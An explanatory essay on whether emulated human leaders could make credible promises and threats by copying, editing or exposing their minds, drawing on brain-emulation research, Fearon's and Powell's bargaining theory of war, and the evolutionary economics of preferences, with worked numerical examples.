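# Could Emulated Leaders Make Credible Commitments by Editing or Exposing Their Minds?

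## What is an emulated leader, and what makes a commitment credible?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for reproducing a particular person's mind in software. Engineers would scan the structure of the person's brain in fine detail, turn the scan into a computer model, and run the model so that it thinks and acts as the person would. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain. An emulated leader is an emulation that holds a state's power to make war and peace, such as an emulated president.

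Emulated leaders matter to the theory of conflict because rational states sometimes fight wars that leave both worse off. According to the bargaining theory of war, one reason is that neither state can trust the other's promises. A human leader can sign a treaty, but cannot show a rival the intention behind the signature or remove the temptation to break the treaty later. An emulation's mind is a file that whoever holds it could in principle copy, store, alter, or let a rival examine. This might allow emulated leaders to make promises that others have good reason to believe. Hardly anyone has written about emulated heads of state, so assessing this possibility requires drawing on neuroscience, the economics of self-binding, and the theory of programs that read each other's code.

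### Emulating a brain

The standard account, in Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), distinguishes emulation from simulation. A simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causal processes behind them, at some suitable level of detail. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may imitate the diarist's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely invent one, because a diary holds far less information than the brain that wrote it. A true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. Similarly, a chatbot trained on a president's speeches could sound right at every press conference and still give a foreign ministry little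 evidence of what the president would do in a crisis that the speeches never covered.

Sandberg and Bostrom write that whole brain emulation requires the ability to scan a brain, interpret the images as a software model, and run a model of that size together with a simulated body. They also assume that detail stops mattering to behaviour below some scale, perhaps that of the synapse or of the concentrations of molecules inside a cell. They accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if no such scale exists.

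*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* hypothesizes that researchers could emulate a brain using a database of its low-level parts and the local rules by which those parts change from moment to moment, even if nobody could explain how the parts add up to intelligence. It grants that researchers would need some functional understanding to know which data matter and to test the result. If the hypothesis is right, engineers might run a leader's mind long before they could say what most of it does.

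The roadmap also defines grades of success, the lowest of which is an inventory of the brain's parts. Well above it is the "individual brain emulation", which resembles one particular brain more than any other and keeps most of that person's memories and skills. Beyond that, Sandberg and Bostrom list an emulation that can fill a social role, one that is conscious, and one that is the same person as the original. An emulated leader has to be an individual emulation that can fill a role. Whether it is conscious or is still the person voters elected matters, but a rival state deciding whether to believe its promise needs only to predict its conduct.

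As of late 2026, researchers can map a fly's whole brain but cannot yet emulate it faithfully. In September 2026, a team from Google and the Janelia Research Campus published the wiring of a male fruit fly's brain and nerve cord, which has over 166,000 neurons according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system includes all 166,000 neurons*. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it the largest brain map to date. A wiring map shows which neurons connect and how often, but not how strong the signal is at each contact or how the contact changes with learning. Троицкий вариант — Наука's *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026) stresses this limit in discussing the fruit-fly "upload" that the start-up Eon Systems announced in March. A 2024 model of the whole fly brain gave every neuron the same firing threshold and time constants, since nobody can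 measure them cell by cell. Zanichelli and colleagues put the largest volume of human brain mapped down to single synapses at about one cubic millimetre of cortex, 0.00007% of the brain, in which researchers had fully checked 104 of some 16,000 neurons. Stanford scientists plan to build a "digital twin" of the human brain from five years of new data, though questions remain about its feasibility, as The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that a human emulation is likely a few decades away. A leader's loyalties and grudges are largely learned, so emulating a leader would require the data on signal strength and learning that wiring maps lack.

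### Four things one can do to a mind in a file

If the technology arrives, the simplest thing it would allow is exact copying. In *The Age of Em* (2016), a forecast of a society of emulations, the economist Robin Hanson expects that anyone with the file and blank hardware could start a second emulation with the same memories and mental habits, which would then diverge from the first as their experiences differed. Each running copy is called an instance, and a government could keep one instance at a summit and another in the cabinet room. The biological original would probably be dead, since Zanichelli and colleagues describe mapping at synaptic resolution as a destructive process that begins with a dead brain. Although the copied files would be identical, Sandberg and Bostrom expect noise or chaos to make emulations of one brain act somewhat differently, within the range one would expect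 of the original.

Anyone who can copy an emulation can also save and restore it with little extra work. A saved state is a stored file of the emulation at one moment, from which an operator can restart it. Hanson estimates that emulations could afford an archive copy at least every five minutes of their own subjective time. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, proposes that an operator regularly replace a working copy with a fresh one from the same saved state, so that its values have no time to drift. A leader who made a promise in January could then be kept as they were when they made it. Restoring also seems able to undo a promise, though Shulman does not pursue this, because anyone with a file from December could bring back the leader from before the promise was made.

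Motive editing, a deliberate change to the emulation's own desires, aversions or dispositions, is harder. Shulman suggests that experimenters could alter the software to mimic drugs, neurosurgery or genetic changes. He expects most of these experiments to leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill and a few to work; the experimenters would delete the failures and keep the rest. Hanson is more cautious, allowing only a limited set of "tweaks" and no useful reorganisation of the mind, because brains are complex and poorly understood. Both accounts fall short of removing one temptation while leaving the rest of a leader's judgement unchanged.

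Inspection, a counterpart's examination of the emulation, consists of testing copies and reading the mind directly. Hanson thinks that emulations could read the surface of each other's minds by putting matching brain areas into matching activation states. The surface is presumably what someone is thinking at the time, but keeping a promise that falls due in ten years depends more on dispositions that may be inactive during the reading.

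These powers require different amounts of knowledge. Copying and saving need only the file. Editing and direct reading need some knowledge of what the parts of the file do. Under the roadmap's hypothesis, engineers could build an emulation largely without that knowledge. Running copies and watching them falls in between, because observers can learn how a mind behaves without knowing how it works.

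### Promises and threats

The modern theory of commitment owes most to the economist Thomas Schelling, author of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). His central and rather odd observation was that a party to a conflict can gain by limiting its own freedom. A party commits itself by giving up options in a way that others can see, so that they change what they do. A commitment is credible when others have good reason to expect its maker to carry it out.

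A rational agent, one who at each moment takes whichever available option it prefers, often has no reason to do what it earlier said it would. As an example of a promise, Schelling describes a kidnapper who has lost his nerve and would like to let his victim go. The victim swears not to go to the police. Both would be better off if the kidnapper believed this, but he knows that once free, the victim will have every reason to talk. Schelling suggests that the victim could confess to a shameful act, or commit one in front of the kidnapper, giving him blackmail material that would make silence the victim's better choice after release.

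Threats fail in the same way. Suppose that a state threatens total war if its neighbour seizes a barren islet. If the neighbour seizes it anyway, a rational government will only protest, because the war would do it far more harm than losing the islet. A neighbour who can work this out in advance is not deterred. Schelling noted that a promise burdens its maker when it succeeds, whereas a threat does so when it fails.

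The blackmail remedy changes the consequences the victim faces if he breaks his promise. An agent might also remove the option to break it, as a general removes the option of retreat by burning the bridge behind his army. A software mind might instead change what it wants, while leaving its options and their consequences the same. Humans can do this only crudely, through means such as habit and upbringing. In every case the other side has to know about the change, because a kidnapper who never hears the confession will not release his victim.

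### The prisoner's dilemma

We can state the problem precisely as a simple game in which two players, A and B, choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If the players are states, cooperating might mean keeping an arms treaty, and defecting might mean secretly building the banned weapons. Each cell of the table lists A's payoff first, and higher numbers are better.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
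|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A therefore gets one point more by defecting, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only their own choice. If one player alone switches from mutual defection to cooperation, that player's payoff falls from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because a player who alone switches to defection raises their payoff from 2 to 3.

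Talking beforehand doesn't help, because a promise to cooperate doesn't change the payoffs in the table. It also doesn't help if A alone binds itself to cooperate unconditionally, because B then defects and A gets 0 instead of the 1 it would get without any commitment.

A conditional commitment does better. Suppose A moves first, and B, who has promised to return cooperation, sees A's choice before replying. An unbound B will break the promise, because 3 beats 2. A foresees this and defects, B defects in reply, and both get 1. Now suppose B is an emulation that can edit itself so that it really prefers to return cooperation, and A can inspect the edited mind. A can then safely cooperate, and both get 2. B gives up the chance of 3, but an A that could predict an unbound B would never have cooperated with it anyway. The edit helps only if A can verify it, because otherwise A has no more reason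 to trust B than before. When both players move at once, each has to make its choice depend on what it reads in the other, which is the situation that the theory of program equilibrium describes.

### Where the question comes from

The paper closest to this question is one Shulman wrote as a visiting fellow at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It describes a "superorganism", a group of related emulations whose members would sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Shulman argued that copies from one saved state start out with the same motives, so testing some of them could reveal the loyalties of the rest. He applied this to two states that distrust each other, each governed by copies from its own lineage. A treaty between them to restrict dangerous technology would fail without inspections. Joint teams of copies from both sides could carry these out inside an open-source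 program that protects the teams from tampering. The teams could send only short, public messages, and regularly resetting them to a saved state would keep them from taking a country's secrets home. The two governments would need to trust the joint teams, but they wouldn't expose their own minds to each other or edit themselves to make their promises credible.

Hanson was unconvinced, and replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He pointed out that organisms and firms share values closely on small scales but much less on large ones, and that even perfectly matched values are compatible with poor coordination. That objection has less force against commitment than against superorganisms, since two rivals who want a treaty need not share values, and each need only be sure of one disposition in the other. His other objection is more damaging to commitment. He wrote that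 it is far from obvious that the values of a large mind can easily be separated from the rest of it. If they cannot, a leader could hardly edit a single motive or show it to a rival on its own.

Hanson's book also describes a more modest device, the "safe". Two emulations each put a short-lived copy into a sealed space, where one copy explains its secret reasons to the other. The only output is a single bit showing whether the listener agreed. Hanson describes rulers using safes to reassure wary citizens, and a ruler could presumably use one to reassure a foreign counterpart.

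Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* presents a philosophical version of the claim, along with doubts about it. The paper, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, is about whether competition or deliberate choice will shape the long run. Assadi observes that a leader's resolve in a standoff is hard to convey because of human biology and because there is no reliable lie detector. He mentions as a speculative possibility that artificial decision-makers with more transparent intentions might find it easier to bargain. He then reports a common view among futurist writers that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do almost all human work, could modify itself to be committed to rewarding those who help it and punishing those who harm it, and could share its code to prove it.

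Assadi does not find the case fully convincing. If AI systems resemble scaled-up versions of today's machine learning, they may be hardly better at understanding their own code, or changing it at will, than we are at understanding or changing our brains. He also thinks it is too early to be very confident that technology will favour transparency over deception. His first doubt seems to apply at least as strongly to emulations, since engineers may copy a human brain without understanding it. He allows that future AI systems might redesign themselves to be easier to read and modify. An emulated leader has less room to do this, because a mind rebuilt to be easier to read might no longer think and act as the original person would.

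## Why do states fight when both would prefer a deal?

A government that expects its rival to cheat on an arms treaty has a reason to cheat too, but that alone is not a reason to go to war. War destroys lives and property, and it ends in a division of land or power that the two governments could in principle have agreed on without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational governments that foresee this sometimes fight anyway. His answer starts from a proof that, under broad conditions, there is a deal that both sides prefer to war.

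### The bargaining range

Suppose states A and B dispute a territory worth 1 to each. In a peaceful deal, A gets a share x and B gets 1 − x. In a war, the winner takes the whole territory, and A wins with probability p. Fighting reduces A's payoff by cA and B's by cB, whoever wins. On average, war therefore gives A a payoff of p − cA and B a payoff of 1 − p − cB.

A prefers the deal if x is greater than p − cA. B prefers it if 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − cB, which is the same as x being less than p + cB. Both sides therefore prefer peace whenever

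p − cA < x < p + cB.

The divisions that both states prefer to fighting make up the bargaining range. Its width is cA + cB, the sum of their costs of fighting, so it exists whenever fighting costs anything. In Fearon's illustration, two players can share $100 by agreement, or pay $20 each to fight for an even chance at the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them (half of $100, less $20), so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

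Two states can each expect to profit from a war and still both do better with a deal, which undercuts the common explanation that states fight when each expects to profit. Slantchev (2005) gives an example in the university lecture *Causes of War*. A and B dispute territory worth $10 billion. A has a 65% chance of winning, and war would cost A $2 billion and B $1 billion. A can therefore expect to gain $4.5 billion by fighting and B $2.5 billion. Those gains total only $7 billion, so a deal can give each side what it would expect from fighting and leave $3 billion to share.

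The proof rests on three assumptions. First, there is some true probability that A would win, even if the two sides estimate it differently. Second, neither leader prefers to gamble, so each would like a guaranteed half of the territory at least as much as an even chance of getting all or none of it. Third, the states can divide the territory as finely as they like. Fearon thinks the second assumption is reasonable for nearly all leaders, with Hitler as a possible exception.

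If a bargaining range exists, explaining war means identifying what stops the two sides from finding a deal inside it or sticking to one. Fearon offers three possibilities: states have private information and a motive to misrepresent it, they cannot commit to keeping the deal, or the stakes cannot be divided.

### Private information

In Slantchev's example, war becomes a risk if A does not know what it would cost B. Suppose A thinks there is a 30% chance the cost is $1 billion, as before, and a 70% chance it is $4 billion. At $1 billion, B will fight if offered less than $2.5 billion. At $4 billion, war would leave B worse off than getting nothing, so B would give up the whole territory without a fight.

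A can safely demand $7.5 billion, which B will accept in either case. Or it can demand everything, which gives it a 70% chance of $10 billion and a 30% chance of a war worth $4.5 billion to A, for an average of $8.35 billion. A does better on average by demanding everything, despite the risk of war. Even if war comes, the gamble was a good one given what A knew.

B would like to tell A that its costs are low, but a B with high costs would say the same, so A learns nothing. Fearon proves a version of this for a model in which B can make any announcement at no cost. As long as A does not choose its demand at random, it makes the same demand whatever B announces, and the risk of war does not change. To be believed, B has to do something that a less determined state would not want to do, such as mobilising troops or staking its leaders' reputations. Some of these signals themselves raise the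 risk of war.

He finds this pattern in the crisis of July 1914. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. Three days earlier, the German secretary of state had written to his ambassador in London that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Russia would have issued the warning whether or not it meant to fight, so German leaders discounted it.

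States also hide their strength. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how far its own army had improved. If Russia had known what Japan knew, Japan could have won concessions. But the Russians had no reason to believe a Japanese boast, and if Japan had explained how it planned to win, it might have lost the advantage that made the plan work, even if the Russians had believed the explanation.

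### Stakes that nobody can divide

The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over the Spanish throne, which two princes cannot share. Rational states might fight over such a prize if the expected losses from war are small enough and no available outcome falls inside the bargaining range. Fearon accepts this logic but doubts that it explains many wars, because states can pay each other, trade one issue against another, or take turns. Mafia bosses have reportedly avoided wars between families by drawing lots for construction contracts. Where governments do not use such arrangements, he suspects that the reason is domestic politics rather than the nature of the prize.

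Leaders may even make a prize indivisible on purpose. Slantchev notes that a government can declare a city an eternal and indivisible part of the nation to force the other side to give way. If both governments do this about the same city, neither can back down easily.

The political scientist Robert Powell went further in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), arguing that indivisibility is not a separate explanation of war. War over an indivisible prize works like a lottery that A wins with probability p and B wins with probability 1 − p, except that the fighting destroys part of the prize's value. Both states would expect to do better by holding a lottery with the same odds and no fighting. But the loser could refuse to hand over the prize and fight for it after all, and the states have no way to make it keep its word. Powell therefore concludes that rationalist theories offer two explanations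 of war, information problems and commitment problems.

### A rising rival

Commitment problems can cause war even when neither state has secrets. In Fearon's main example, each state knows exactly how strong the other is and what the other wants, but they still fight because one of them is growing stronger.

Suppose the territory now yields a benefit of 1 in every period, forever. Both states value a benefit one period away at δ times its value today, where δ is between 0 and 1, so the whole stream is worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ). In each period A demands a share, and B either accepts it or goes to war. The winner of a war keeps the territory permanently. A wins with probability p1 if they fight in the first period and with a higher probability, p2, if they fight later.

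To find out what B will do, start with the second period, when A is already strong. By fighting then, B would get (1 − p2)/(1 − δ) − cB. A will demand the largest share that B will put up with, which is p2 + cB(1 − δ) in every period, and this leaves B with exactly what it would get from war. Now go back to the first period. The most that a still weak A can offer is the entire territory for that one period. So the best that peace can give B is

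1 + δ[(1 − p2)/(1 − δ) − cB],

while attacking at once gives it

(1 − p1)/(1 − δ) − cB.

B attacks if the second amount is larger than the first. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and cancelling the terms they share reduces this to

δp2 − p1 > cB(1 − δ)².

In words, B attacks when A's expected gain in strength is large compared with what war would cost B.

Suppose δ = 0.9, so the whole stream is worth 10. Suppose also that A's chance of winning will rise from 0.3 to 0.7, and that each side loses 2 by fighting. If B attacks now, it expects 0.7 × 10 − 2 = 5, and A expects 0.3 × 10 − 2 = 1. The war destroys 4 of the 10 that the two states could have shared.

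If B waits, A will demand 0.7 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.9 of the territory from the second period on. B will keep 0.1 a period, worth 1 in total at that point, or 0.9 discounted to the first period. Even if A gives up the whole territory in the first period, B gets only 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 by waiting. Attacking in the first period is worth 5, so B attacks. The formula gives the same answer, because δp2 − p1 is 0.33, which is more than cB(1 − δ)² at 0.02.

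Now suppose A could bind itself to take 0.3 of the territory in every period forever, however strong it became. B would get 0.7 × 10 = 7 and A would get 0.3 × 10 = 3, so both would be better off than if they fought.

| | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| B attacks now | 1 | 5 |
| Peace, with A free to demand more later | 8.1 | 1.9 at most |
| Peace, with A bound to take 0.3 for ever | 3 | 7 |

A cannot make its promise believable without some way to bind itself. Once strong, it could raise its demand from 0.3 to 0.9, which would be worth 9 to it instead of 3. B can foresee this, so A ends up with 1 when it could have had 3. A's leader would therefore gain from being unable to want more than 0.3 later, and motive editing might make that possible for an emulation.

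Fearon notes two easily missed features of this kind of war. First, B attacks because it expects a peace on much worse terms later, not because it expects A to attack. Second, B's distrust comes from the temptation created by the new balance of power rather than from doubts about A's character. Almost any government in A's position would face that temptation, so B may distrust A even if it understands A perfectly and A is no greedier than any other state.

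B also has a commitment problem. Once A is strong, A would get 0.7 × 10 − 2 = 5 from a war, the same as from holding half the territory forever. If B could commit now to fighting later unless A settled for slightly more than half, A would settle, and B would not need to attack in the first period. But when the time came, B would gain little by carrying out the threat, and A knows this.

A rising state can sometimes avoid a preventive attack by giving away part of its new strength. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too, as an example. No such arrangement was available in 1914. German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have wanted to promise not to press Austria too hard in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced that promise. Once Russia was stronger,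 Austria would have had to accept a more aggressive Russian policy. Fearon thinks fear of Russia's growth made German leaders more willing to risk war. He does not claim it was the only cause, since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

### First strikes and strategic ground

Sometimes attacking first gives a state an advantage. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back but prefers peace to an open gunfight. Both would accept a deal to leave each other alone, but without a sheriff neither can trust the other to keep it. Repeated dealings do not help, because a gunslinger who trusts the wrong man is killed the first time.

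In the one-period model, let pf be A's chance of winning if it strikes first and ps its chance if B does. A will now hold back only if its share x is at least pf − cA, and B only if x is at most ps + cB. No deal can meet both conditions when pf − ps is larger than cA + cB. Suppose the states are evenly matched and war costs each of them 0.1. With no first-strike advantage, any x from 0.4 to 0.6 keeps the peace. If whoever attacks first wins with probability 0.65, each side needs at least 0.55 of the territory to hold back, and there isn't enough for both.

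Not every offensive weapon has this effect. Weapons that only reduce the losses and expense of attacking narrow the range of deals both sides would accept without creating a commitment problem, and weapons that make total defeat more likely for both sides may make war less attractive. Fearon also doubts that first-strike advantages often eliminate the range. Europe's leaders in 1914 held extreme views about the value of striking first, but they had lived at peace with the same weapons for years. He thinks it more plausible that such advantages shrink the range, making it easier for other problems, such as bluffing, to prevent a deal.

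The third commitment problem arises when the disputed object is a source of strength. A state might give up a hilltop if its rival would then ask for nothing more, but holding the hilltop would put the rival in a stronger position to demand more later. In 1939 the Soviet Union wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they believed he would use the islands to press for further concessions, and the Winter War followed, though Fearon suggests both sides wanted to avoid it.

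This problem arises only under special conditions. Powell describes a later model of Fearon's in which one state takes land a little at a time and each gain makes it a little stronger. The two states never fight, because at every step the losing side does no better by going to war than by giving up the next slice. They fight only if some piece of land, such as a mountain pass, abruptly changes the chance of victory. Powell finds that if war always destroys a fraction d of what is at stake, and the state giving ground also sets the terms, this change must be at least d/(1 − d). For example, if war destroys a fifth of the value, the pass would have to shift the chance of victory by at least 25 percentage points.

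### What the three have in common

Powell argues that rising rivals, first strikes and strategic territory are versions of one problem. In all three, two sides are dividing a stream of benefits, and neither can commit to a future division. Either side can use force to secure a share of the stream, but fighting destroys part of it. Bargaining can break down when the share that one side could secure by force is about to grow quickly.

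Write V for the value of the whole stream, and MA and MB for what A and B could each get by fighting. If A is the side that is growing stronger, war is unavoidable in Powell's model when

δ × MA(next period) − MA(now) > V − [MA(now) + MB(now)].

The left side measures how fast A's power is growing, and the right side is what the two states save by not fighting. If the growth exceeds the saving, A cannot credibly offer enough to keep B from attacking.

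A rising rival gains power from something outside the bargaining, such as a faster-growing economy. When there is a first-strike advantage, negotiating itself strengthens the rival, because a state that sits down to talk gives up its chance to strike first and hands that chance to the rival. When the dispute is over strategic ground, conceding the ground strengthens the rival.

The worked example meets Fearon's condition for war but not Powell's, which is stricter. In Fearon's model A sets the terms, so once strong it takes everything that the two states save by avoiding war. Powell asks whether any believable peace would satisfy B, including one in which a strong A takes no more than it could win by fighting. In the example that amount is 5, which leaves 5 for B. Seen from the first period, B would get 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 by waiting, more than the 5 it gets by attacking. So a rise from 0.3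 to 0.7 leads to war if A will drive the hardest possible bargain, but not necessarily otherwise. If A's chance rose to 0.8 instead, A could get 6 by fighting, B could expect at most 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 by waiting, and B would attack even if A would take only 6. Under Fearon's condition, a rise from 0.3 to 0.36 would be enough to cause war.

Powell also describes a commitment problem in which power does not shift. A state that must arm heavily for ever to deter a rival may decide that a war to remove the rival would cost less. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to "some form of dictatorial government".

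### How often do commitment problems lead to war?

The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, claimed that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, which would make fear of a rising rival their main cause. The political scientist Jack Levy, whom Fearon also cites, argues that this fear is rarely enough to cause a war by itself. Both claims can be true if the fear is common but usually leads to war only in combination with other causes, as seems to have happened in 1914.

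Long wars are indirect evidence that commitment problems cause some wars. If two states fight only because they disagree about who is stronger, a few battles should settle the question. Slantchev reports that half of all wars between states last less than about six months, which fits that account. But of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. Powell doubts that the fighters still lacked information about each other after so long, citing Fearon's observation that after a few years both sides in an insurgency usually understand each other's abilities and resolve well. Long wars between states are rarer, but they are among the most destructive. The evidence for commitment problems works only by elimination, and leaders may also prolong a war to save their own careers.

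Powell's main historical case is the Second World War. Britain made concessions while it was unsure of Hitler's aims, and resolved to fight after he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia and his aims became clearer. If ignorance had been the cause, Britain would have made him a sufficient offer once it learned what he wanted, but better information made war more likely. Powell grants that Germany was uncertain about Britain's resolve and that this may have affected when the war began.

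The most direct studies look at how wars end. Reiter's *How Wars End* (2009) argues that whether a country settles for limited terms depends on what it has learned about the enemy's strength and resolve, and on whether it fears that the enemy would break a peace agreement. A country with that fear may fight on for total victory, because a completely defeated enemy cannot go back on a deal. Reiter tests this on more than twenty cases, with chapters on the American Civil War, Germany in 1917–18, the wars between Finland and the Soviet Union, the Allies in 1940–42, Japan in 1944–45 and Korea. Alex Weisiger's *Logics of War* (2013) applies the idea to unusually long wars. It distinguishes wars that begin when a declining power attacks a rising one from wars in which one side accepts only unconditional surrender because it believes the other will never keep any bargain.

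These books are good evidence that distrust of promises can prolong a war, but weaker evidence about how many wars it starts. Reiter chose his cases to study how wars end, and a government may come to distrust its enemy only after years of fighting, whatever started the war. The historical record therefore supports treating commitment problems as a real and sometimes decisive cause of war, but it is not enough to reliably estimate the percentage of wars they cause.

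### Do real leaders behave like this?

The most common objection to this approach is that real governments are not rational single actors. Leaders believe their own propaganda, and they often gain from wars in which other people die. Two teams of analysts with the same facts can disagree about who would win simply because war is complicated, whereas the theory assumes that fully rational people with the same information would agree.

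Fearon accepts that such failings matter, perhaps a great deal, but argues that we cannot tell how much until we know what rational states would do. Slantchev adds that war between rational leaders is the hardest to explain. If even they would sometimes fight, goodwill and better judgement would not be enough to end war, and mistakes and anger would only make it more likely.

The reply justifies studying rational states first, but it does not show that real wars follow the theory, and on one point Fearon's own evidence counts against the theory. If leaders reasoned as it describes, a rival's firmness in a crisis should sometimes convince them that the rival is stronger than they had thought and that they are less likely to win. Fearon writes that he knows of no clear instance of this in any international crisis. Leaders do, however, often revise their view of how willing the other side is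 to fight.

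## Could a leader bind itself by editing its own motives?

An emulated leader in Fearon's example of a rising state might edit its motives to make a promise or threat believable, but it would have to decide which motive to change. It could give itself an aversion to breaking one particular promise, weaken its desire for the disputed territory, or give itself a disposition to retaliate against certain acts even when doing so left it worse off. Engineers may never be able to change a copied brain so precisely. If they could, the example shows how large each change would need to be.

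### How strong an aversion?

In the example, where the whole territory is worth 10, A promises to take only 0.3 of it in each period, though it could take 0.9 once it is strong. Suppose A's leader has edited itself to suffer a loss of L if it breaks the promise. The leader gets 3 by keeping the promise and 9 − L by breaking it, so it keeps the promise if L is more than 6. It has to mind breaking the promise more than losing six-tenths of the territory forever. If the edit works, the leader never suffers the loss L.

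For any promised share s, the gain from breaking the promise is

(p2 − s)/(1 − δ) + cB,

where p2 is a strong A's chance of winning a war, cB is B's cost of fighting, and δ is the value of a benefit one period away. With the numbers above this is 0.4/0.1 + 2 = 6. The leader has to choose L before it knows how strong A will become. If A's chance of winning rises to 0.8 instead of 0.7, the gain is 7, and an aversion of 6.5 fails. A weaker aversion is enough if the deal is better for A. B prefers a reliable peace to attacking at once as long as A takes less than half of the territory. If A promises to take 0.49, the gain from breaking the promise is only 4.1.

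How long the guilt lasts also matters. Guilt that cost the leader 0.6 every period forever would add up to 6. If it halved each period, as human guilt might, it would have to start above 3.3 to exceed that total. The aversion must also cover small breaches. Raising A's share from 0.3 to 0.35 is worth 0.5, and a leader who minded only flagrant betrayal could do this repeatedly.

### Wanting less, or wanting revenge

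Weakening the desire for the territory works less well. If A's leader cares half as much about the territory, breaking the promise still gains it 3, down from 6. In Fearon's model, B can only accept a demand or fight, so A raises its demand as long as it wants more land at all. The edit would have to remove all desire for any land beyond 0.3.

A weaker desire also affects A's conduct outside the treaty. At half strength, the leader values the promised 0.3 at 1.5, which is less than the 2 that A loses by fighting a war. The leader would not fight to keep that share even if it were certain to win, and a rival who knew this could take it. If the leader instead gave itself an aversion to breaking one promise, it would be as ready as before to defend what the promise allows it.

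A disposition to retaliate would help the declining state, B, by making its threat to fight later believable. If A later demanded a little more than half of the territory, accepting would leave B with nearly 5, while fighting would give it 1, so B's leader would need an urge to retaliate worth about 4. If A knew about the urge, it would settle, because war is worth only 5 to it. But if A misjudged B, the edit would cause a war that an unedited leader would have avoided, whereas a leader with an aversion to breaking its promise only gives up some land.

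### Choosing one's own preferences

Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, asked which preferences a self-interested person would choose to have. Some opportunities are open only to people who can bind themselves to do things that will later seem unattractive. In his model, people have the tastes that best solve this commitment problem, and these are very different from the selfish tastes economists normally assume. Frank gives the example of blushing, which may expose a lie and embarrass the liar but gives a known blusher a great advantage where trust matters.

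Frank extended the idea to the emotions in *Passions Within Reason* (1988). Guilt makes cheating unpleasant even when nobody would find out, much like an aversion to breaking promises, and anger makes people take revenge when it isn't worth the trouble, much like a disposition to retaliate. On this view, evolution has already given people rough versions of both edits, and an emulated leader would adjust their strength and targets.

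In 1992, the economists Werner Güth and Menachem Yaari formalized the evolutionary argument in what economists now call the indirect evolutionary approach. In their model, preferences determine how people act, those actions determine their material payoffs, and preferences that lead to higher payoffs spread. In the simple two-player game Güth and Yaari studied, a taste for reciprocity could survive when players knew each other's preferences.

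The prisoner's dilemma in which B sees A's choice before replying shows why. Some Bs are opportunists, who always betray a cooperator for 3 points, and others are reciprocators, who dislike betrayal enough to return cooperation and get 2. If A can tell them apart, it cooperates only with reciprocators, who get 2 while opportunists get 1, so reciprocity spreads. If A cannot tell them apart, it has to treat them alike, and when it cooperates, opportunists get 3 and reciprocators get 2, so opportunism spreads. Once fewer than half of the Bs are reciprocators, A does better by defecting against everyone.

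Strategic delegation reaches similar results without changing anyone's preferences. Schelling observed that extortionists hire thugs and sadists because victims believe such people will carry out threats. A company's owner can likewise pay a manager in a way that makes the manager compete harder than the owner would. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) proved in *Observable Contracts* that when each player appoints an agent under a contract that everyone knows, every Pareto optimal outcome (one that nobody could improve on without making someone else worse off) can become the only equilibrium. Mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma is one such outcome.

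An emulated leader who edits itself in effect delegates to its later self. The edit serves as the contract, and the result applies only if rivals know about it. One advantage over hiring someone is that the later self would share all of the leader's knowledge and most of its aims.

### An edit that nobody can see

If B cannot observe whether A's leader has edited itself, B's decision cannot depend on the edit. Whatever B does, an unedited leader does at least as well as an edited one, because it can break the promise if that serves it better. B can work this out, so it will expect no edit. This holds even if everyone knows the leader would benefit from being bound, because the benefit comes from B believing that the leader is bound, and the leader would rather be believed without making the edit.

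Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya proved a general version in *Evolution of Preferences* (2007). An outcome is evolutionarily stable if no small group with different preferences can do better and spread. When players can see each other's preferences, only efficient outcomes are stable. When preferences are hidden, any stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the original game, which in the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection.

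They also found that an inefficient equilibrium may stop being stable even if players only rarely see each other's preferences, since newcomers can cooperate when they recognise each other and otherwise behave like everyone else. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, showed that this depends on how much each observation reveals. If an observation reveals almost nothing about the other player, every strict Nash equilibrium stays stable, however often players get to observe. (An equilibrium is strict if any player who changes their choice alone does worse.) These theorems are about populations rather than a single treaty, but they suggest that a rare but conclusive inspection is more useful to a leader than constant vague impressions.

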